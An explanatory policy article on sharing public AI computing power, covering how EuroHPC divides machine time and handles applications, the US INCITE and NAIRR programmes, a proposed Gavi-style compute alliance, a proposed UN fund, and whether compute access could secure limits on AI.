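The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an international body that buys supercomputers together with European governments and decides who uses them. Researchers and companies get time on the machines, mostly for free. Its AI machines are small compared with the largest private clusters, but its rules for sharing them are already in use. The United States has similar national programmes, and some proposals would share computing power worldwide.

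### Members, votes and money

The EU created EuroHPC in 2018. Under the 2021 regulation that now governs it, the members include the EU, its 27 countries, Iceland and Norway. Montenegro, North Macedonia, Switzerland and Turkey can belong if they take part in one of the EU programmes that fund it. Two industry associations are also members, but only the European Commission and the member countries sit on the Governing Board.

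The Commission has half of the board's votes. When the board cannot reach consensus on general matters, a decision needs the Commission's vote and at least half of the countries' votes, so neither side can act alone. Disputes with the centres that host the machines go to the EU's Court of Justice, so EuroHPC avoids some of the trouble AFRINIC had with a single national court.

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the EU, 2026) allows the EU to contribute up to €4.12 billion, which participating countries must at least match. Pelegrin (2026) puts the total investment in supercomputers and AI Factories at about €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. An AI Factory is a supercomputer designed for AI, with staff who help companies and researchers use it.

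### Who gets the hours

EuroHPC divides machine time according to who paid:

EU share of time = EU contribution ÷ total cost of the machine

The regulation caps the result, and the host countries get the remaining time on the supercomputers. Different rules apply to AI gigafactories, the much larger sites that EuroHPC is now trying to get built.

| Machine | EU's maximum share | Who gets the rest |
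|---|---|---|
| High-end supercomputer | 50% | Host country or countries |
| Mid-range supercomputer | 35% | Host country or countries |
| AI gigafactory | 17% under the basic formula | Countries that contribute, in proportion to their money, and the companies that build it |

Germany's JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. They provide about 210 million chip-hours a year. The EU can have at most 105 million of these, and EuroHPC may sell up to a fifth of the EU's hours to commercial users at market prices. Public bodies and small companies working on innovations pay nothing. Most users other than small companies must share their results openly.

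The hosts must have the hours of use audited and send EuroHPC a report every January. EuroHPC therefore knows who used its share of each machine and for how long, which is more than any government knows about most private clusters.

### A start-up applies

Companies can apply to the AI Factories in three ways, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. Researchers and EU-funded projects have a separate route, described in *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre. In the table, a node is a server, which usually holds several chips.

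| Route | Hours on offer | How EuroHPC decides |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | A small allocation for testing | First come, first served, within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 chip-hours over at most 3 months | First come, first served, within 4 working days |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 chip-hours over at most a year | Experts select projects after each of two monthly deadlines |
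| AI for Science | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours over 6 months | Scientists review proposals, taking about a month |

Suppose a start-up in Vilnius wants to adapt a speech model to Lithuanian. Under the rules in EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* and EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, its application would go roughly like this:

1. The company checks that it is eligible. Lithuania is on the list of countries, as are Britain, Ukraine and Tunisia.
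2. It chooses one machine and asks online for 50,000 chip-hours over three months.
3. EuroHPC checks the application and replies within four working days.
4. The company trains its model free of charge, with help from the AI Factory's experts.
5. It sends EuroHPC a report at the end and credits the machine in any related publications.

The allocation would keep about 23 chips busy for three months. If they were H100s running at 35% utilisation, they would do about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6% of the EU AI Act's threshold. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the start-up would otherwise pay $100,000.

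Fast Lane does not rank the speech model against other companies' proposals, but EuroHPC compares proposals on merit when applicants want more computing time. The EuroHPC JU (2024) call for AI projects scored each proposal from 0 to 5 on three criteria and set pass marks. For regular scientific access, a committee of scientists and engineers ranks the proposals and recommends which should get time. The Governing Board approves the awards for the largest scientific projects, most recently in November 2026.

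Adra (2025), an association for AI, data and robotics, reports that companies can share up to 30% of EuroHPC's computing time for industrial AI innovation. On JUPITER, that would be enough for about 630 Fast Lane allocations a year. An applicant refused these free hours can still rent chips from a cloud company if it has the money.

### How much of the world's compute is this?

Pelegrin expects the largest AI Factories to have about 25,000 advanced AI processors each. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in the same year, 2026. If all 25,000 processors were B200s, they would equal about 57,000 H100s, or 4% of Colossus 2. At full size, Colossus 2 could do the Lithuanian start-up's three months of work in about two minutes.

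There are 19 AI Factories, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). If each had 25,000 B200s, together they would have about 5% of the world's AI compute, and the EU's half would be 2.5%. The true share is much smaller because most sites will have fewer chips and many are still waiting for them. In January, Axner (2026) listed ten AI Factories that did not yet have their new systems. The one in Poznań was "in preparation" then, and the board approved launching the tender for its machine only in November.

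EuroHPC controls enough computing time to train a model that European law would regulate. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 8 million H100 hours, or 8% of the EU's yearly time on JUPITER. But that would displace many climate models and protein simulations, and the leading companies now train models with far more than 10^25 FLOP.

The gigafactories are meant to narrow this gap. EuroHPC plans up to seven, and each must have at least three to four times as many processors as the most powerful AI Factories, or perhaps 75,000 to 100,000. In November EuroHPC postponed one of the two deadlines for bids to February 2027 because some countries needed more time to approve their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Even on the original schedule, the sites would open in the second half of 2028. If the largest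 private data centre keeps doubling every seven months, it will be about eight times its present size by September 2028.

### INCITE and NAIRR

The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme has allocated time on government supercomputers since the early 2000s. It gives out up to 60% of the time on the department's most powerful open-science machines, including Frontier in Tennessee and Aurora in Illinois. Outside scientists judge the research, and the computing centres check that the applicant's software can make good use of such a large machine. Researchers in other countries can also apply. Aurora has about 64,000 graphics chips, so 60% of its time is equivalent to full use of about 38,000 chips.

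The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which Harris and Deb wanted to copy internationally, began as a pilot in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation. Federal agencies and companies supply the resources it shares. Nvidia pledged contributions worth $30 million and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. The task force that designed NAIRR had asked for $2.6 billion over six years.

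INCITE can plan years ahead because the government owns the machines. NAIRR can offer newer commercial systems without buying them, but the companies that provide them choose how much to give and can stop. That would give the companies leverage if NAIRR ever tried to set conditions on how they used their other chips.

### A Gavi for AI

At the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, Fabro Steibel, who runs the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, proposed an equivalent of Gavi for computing power. Gavi is an alliance of governments, foundations, UN agencies and vaccine makers that has bought vaccines for poorer countries since 2000. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025) reports him saying that Brazil has 1% of the world's data centres but only 0.2% of its computing power. He does not think every country needs its own machines, so the alliance could also buy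 time on machines elsewhere.

Steibel's alliance would have three working groups. One would raise money and account for it, another would decide what to buy, and the third would decide how to share what was bought. He credits this arrangement with helping Gavi reach the point where it buys more than a third of the world's vaccines each year.

The other panellists liked the idea but saw different obstacles. Elena Estavillo Flores, a former Mexican telecommunications regulator, said that Latin American governments could not afford the investment alone and that private companies would have to contribute. She also wanted local institutions to help decide how people used the computing power. Alisson O'Beirne of the Canadian government said that countries could negotiate better together, and that markets alone would not make access fair. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI replied that unequal access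 was only part of the problem, because "everyone needs more". Her company had underestimated how many chips it would need to serve its users.

Her point matters a great deal for pooled buying. Gavi brought vaccine makers orders from countries that could not have paid on their own, so the makers could accept lower prices and still gain. But chipmakers already have customers who will pay full price for nearly everything they can produce, so a poorer group of buyers would get few discounts and might have to wait.

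Gavi had the same trouble during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it helped run COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines for the whole world. Rich countries ordered early and India restricted exports. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until January 2022. An alliance for compute would start during a similar shortage and also need American export licences for many of its chips.

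Donors can also stop giving. On 25 June 2025, the US health secretary announced that the United States would stop funding Gavi.

The largest new sum the panel discussed was $10 million from Canadian and British development bodies for a computing network. At $2 per chip-hour, that money would pay for about 570 H100 chips for a year.

### The UN's proposed fund

In September 2024, the UN's Advisory Body recommended a fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and training. Later that month, governments asked Secretary-General Guterres for ways to finance such help through voluntary contributions. The fund was still a proposal in February 2026, when he called for it at an AI summit in New Delhi and set a target of $3 billion.

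If the UN raised the full amount and spent it all on H100s at an illustrative $30,000 each, it could buy 100,000, or about 0.5% of the world's AI compute. If 100 countries shared them equally, each would get 1,000 chips, enough to train one model at the European threshold in about eleven months. But the fund would also have to pay for buildings, electricity and staff, so each country would get far fewer chips. The countries might do better to pool their computing hours, as EuroHPC's members do, and let experts choose a few large projects.

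### Access in exchange for limits

Some supporters of sharing computing power see it as a way to get countries to accept limits on AI. A country with no large clusters loses nothing today by promising not to build one, but it may want one in ten years, and by then the promise could have made the lead of the United States and China permanent. Computing time would give the country something in return, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian technology to countries that forgo nuclear weapons.

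Some evidence suggests that access to computing power can win concessions. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment and cut its ties with Chinese suppliers when it wanted American chips and investment from Microsoft. But G42 was seeking a large supply of the best chips, and a few thousand hours on a shared machine would be a much weaker offer to a country with similar ambitions.

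Shared computing time, like rented computing, is easier to withdraw if a country breaks its promise than exported chips are to take back. For the same reason, a government may not want to rely on shared time. Europe could rent far more American computing power than it does, but its governments are spending billions on their own machines to depend less on foreign suppliers. Brazil or Indonesia could reasonably want their own machines too.

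The bargain also has the same weakness as a UN agency. It would most influence countries that cannot carry out the biggest training runs anyway. An offer of access is most useful for countries such as Malaysia, which host large data centres that foreign developers might use but have little compute under their own control.

### Can shared time bind the companies that own the chips?

Offering free computing gives a governing body influence over those who want it. EuroHPC can reject the Lithuanian start-up or require it to write a report. It cannot influence the owner of Colossus 2 in this way, because a company with the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s does not need 50,000 chip-hours.

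Paying for part of a private machine gives public funders more control. Under the Council of the EU's 2026 rules, each gigafactory must have a public body that represents the Commission and the countries paying for it. The companies that run the site need this body's approval before they give access to non-EU organisations that might raise security or strategic concerns. They also need its approval to sell control of the site or move critical equipment out of the EU. If a Gulf company wanted to rent 20,000 of the site's chips, the public body could refuse. But these provisions do not require approval for a French company's training run, however large.

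This kind of control is expensive. For a gigafactory, the EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match it. To pay a combined 34% of the cost of the chips in a cluster like Colossus 2, at the same illustrative price, governments would need about $14 billion, more than EuroHPC's whole investment for 2021 to 2027. The owner would also have to want public money, and a company that can raise money on the scale of OpenAI's Stargate project has little reason to let a public body choose its customers. In the IGF's *WS 462 Bridging the Compute Divide A Global Alliance for AI* (2025), Lau-Schindewolf described Stargate as a $500 billion plan over four years, with SoftBank responsible for the financing.

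Harris and Deb's idea of making companies reserve capacity for researchers would need a law, but a pooled buyer could impose some conditions without one. Gavi generally buys only vaccines that the World Health Organization has approved, so manufacturers that want its orders must meet the organization's standards. An alliance for compute could similarly rent only from cloud companies that report their large training customers to an international registry. Smaller providers might well agree in return for a steady contract. A developer that kept its whole cluster for its own models could ignore the condition because it would have nothing to sell to the alliance.
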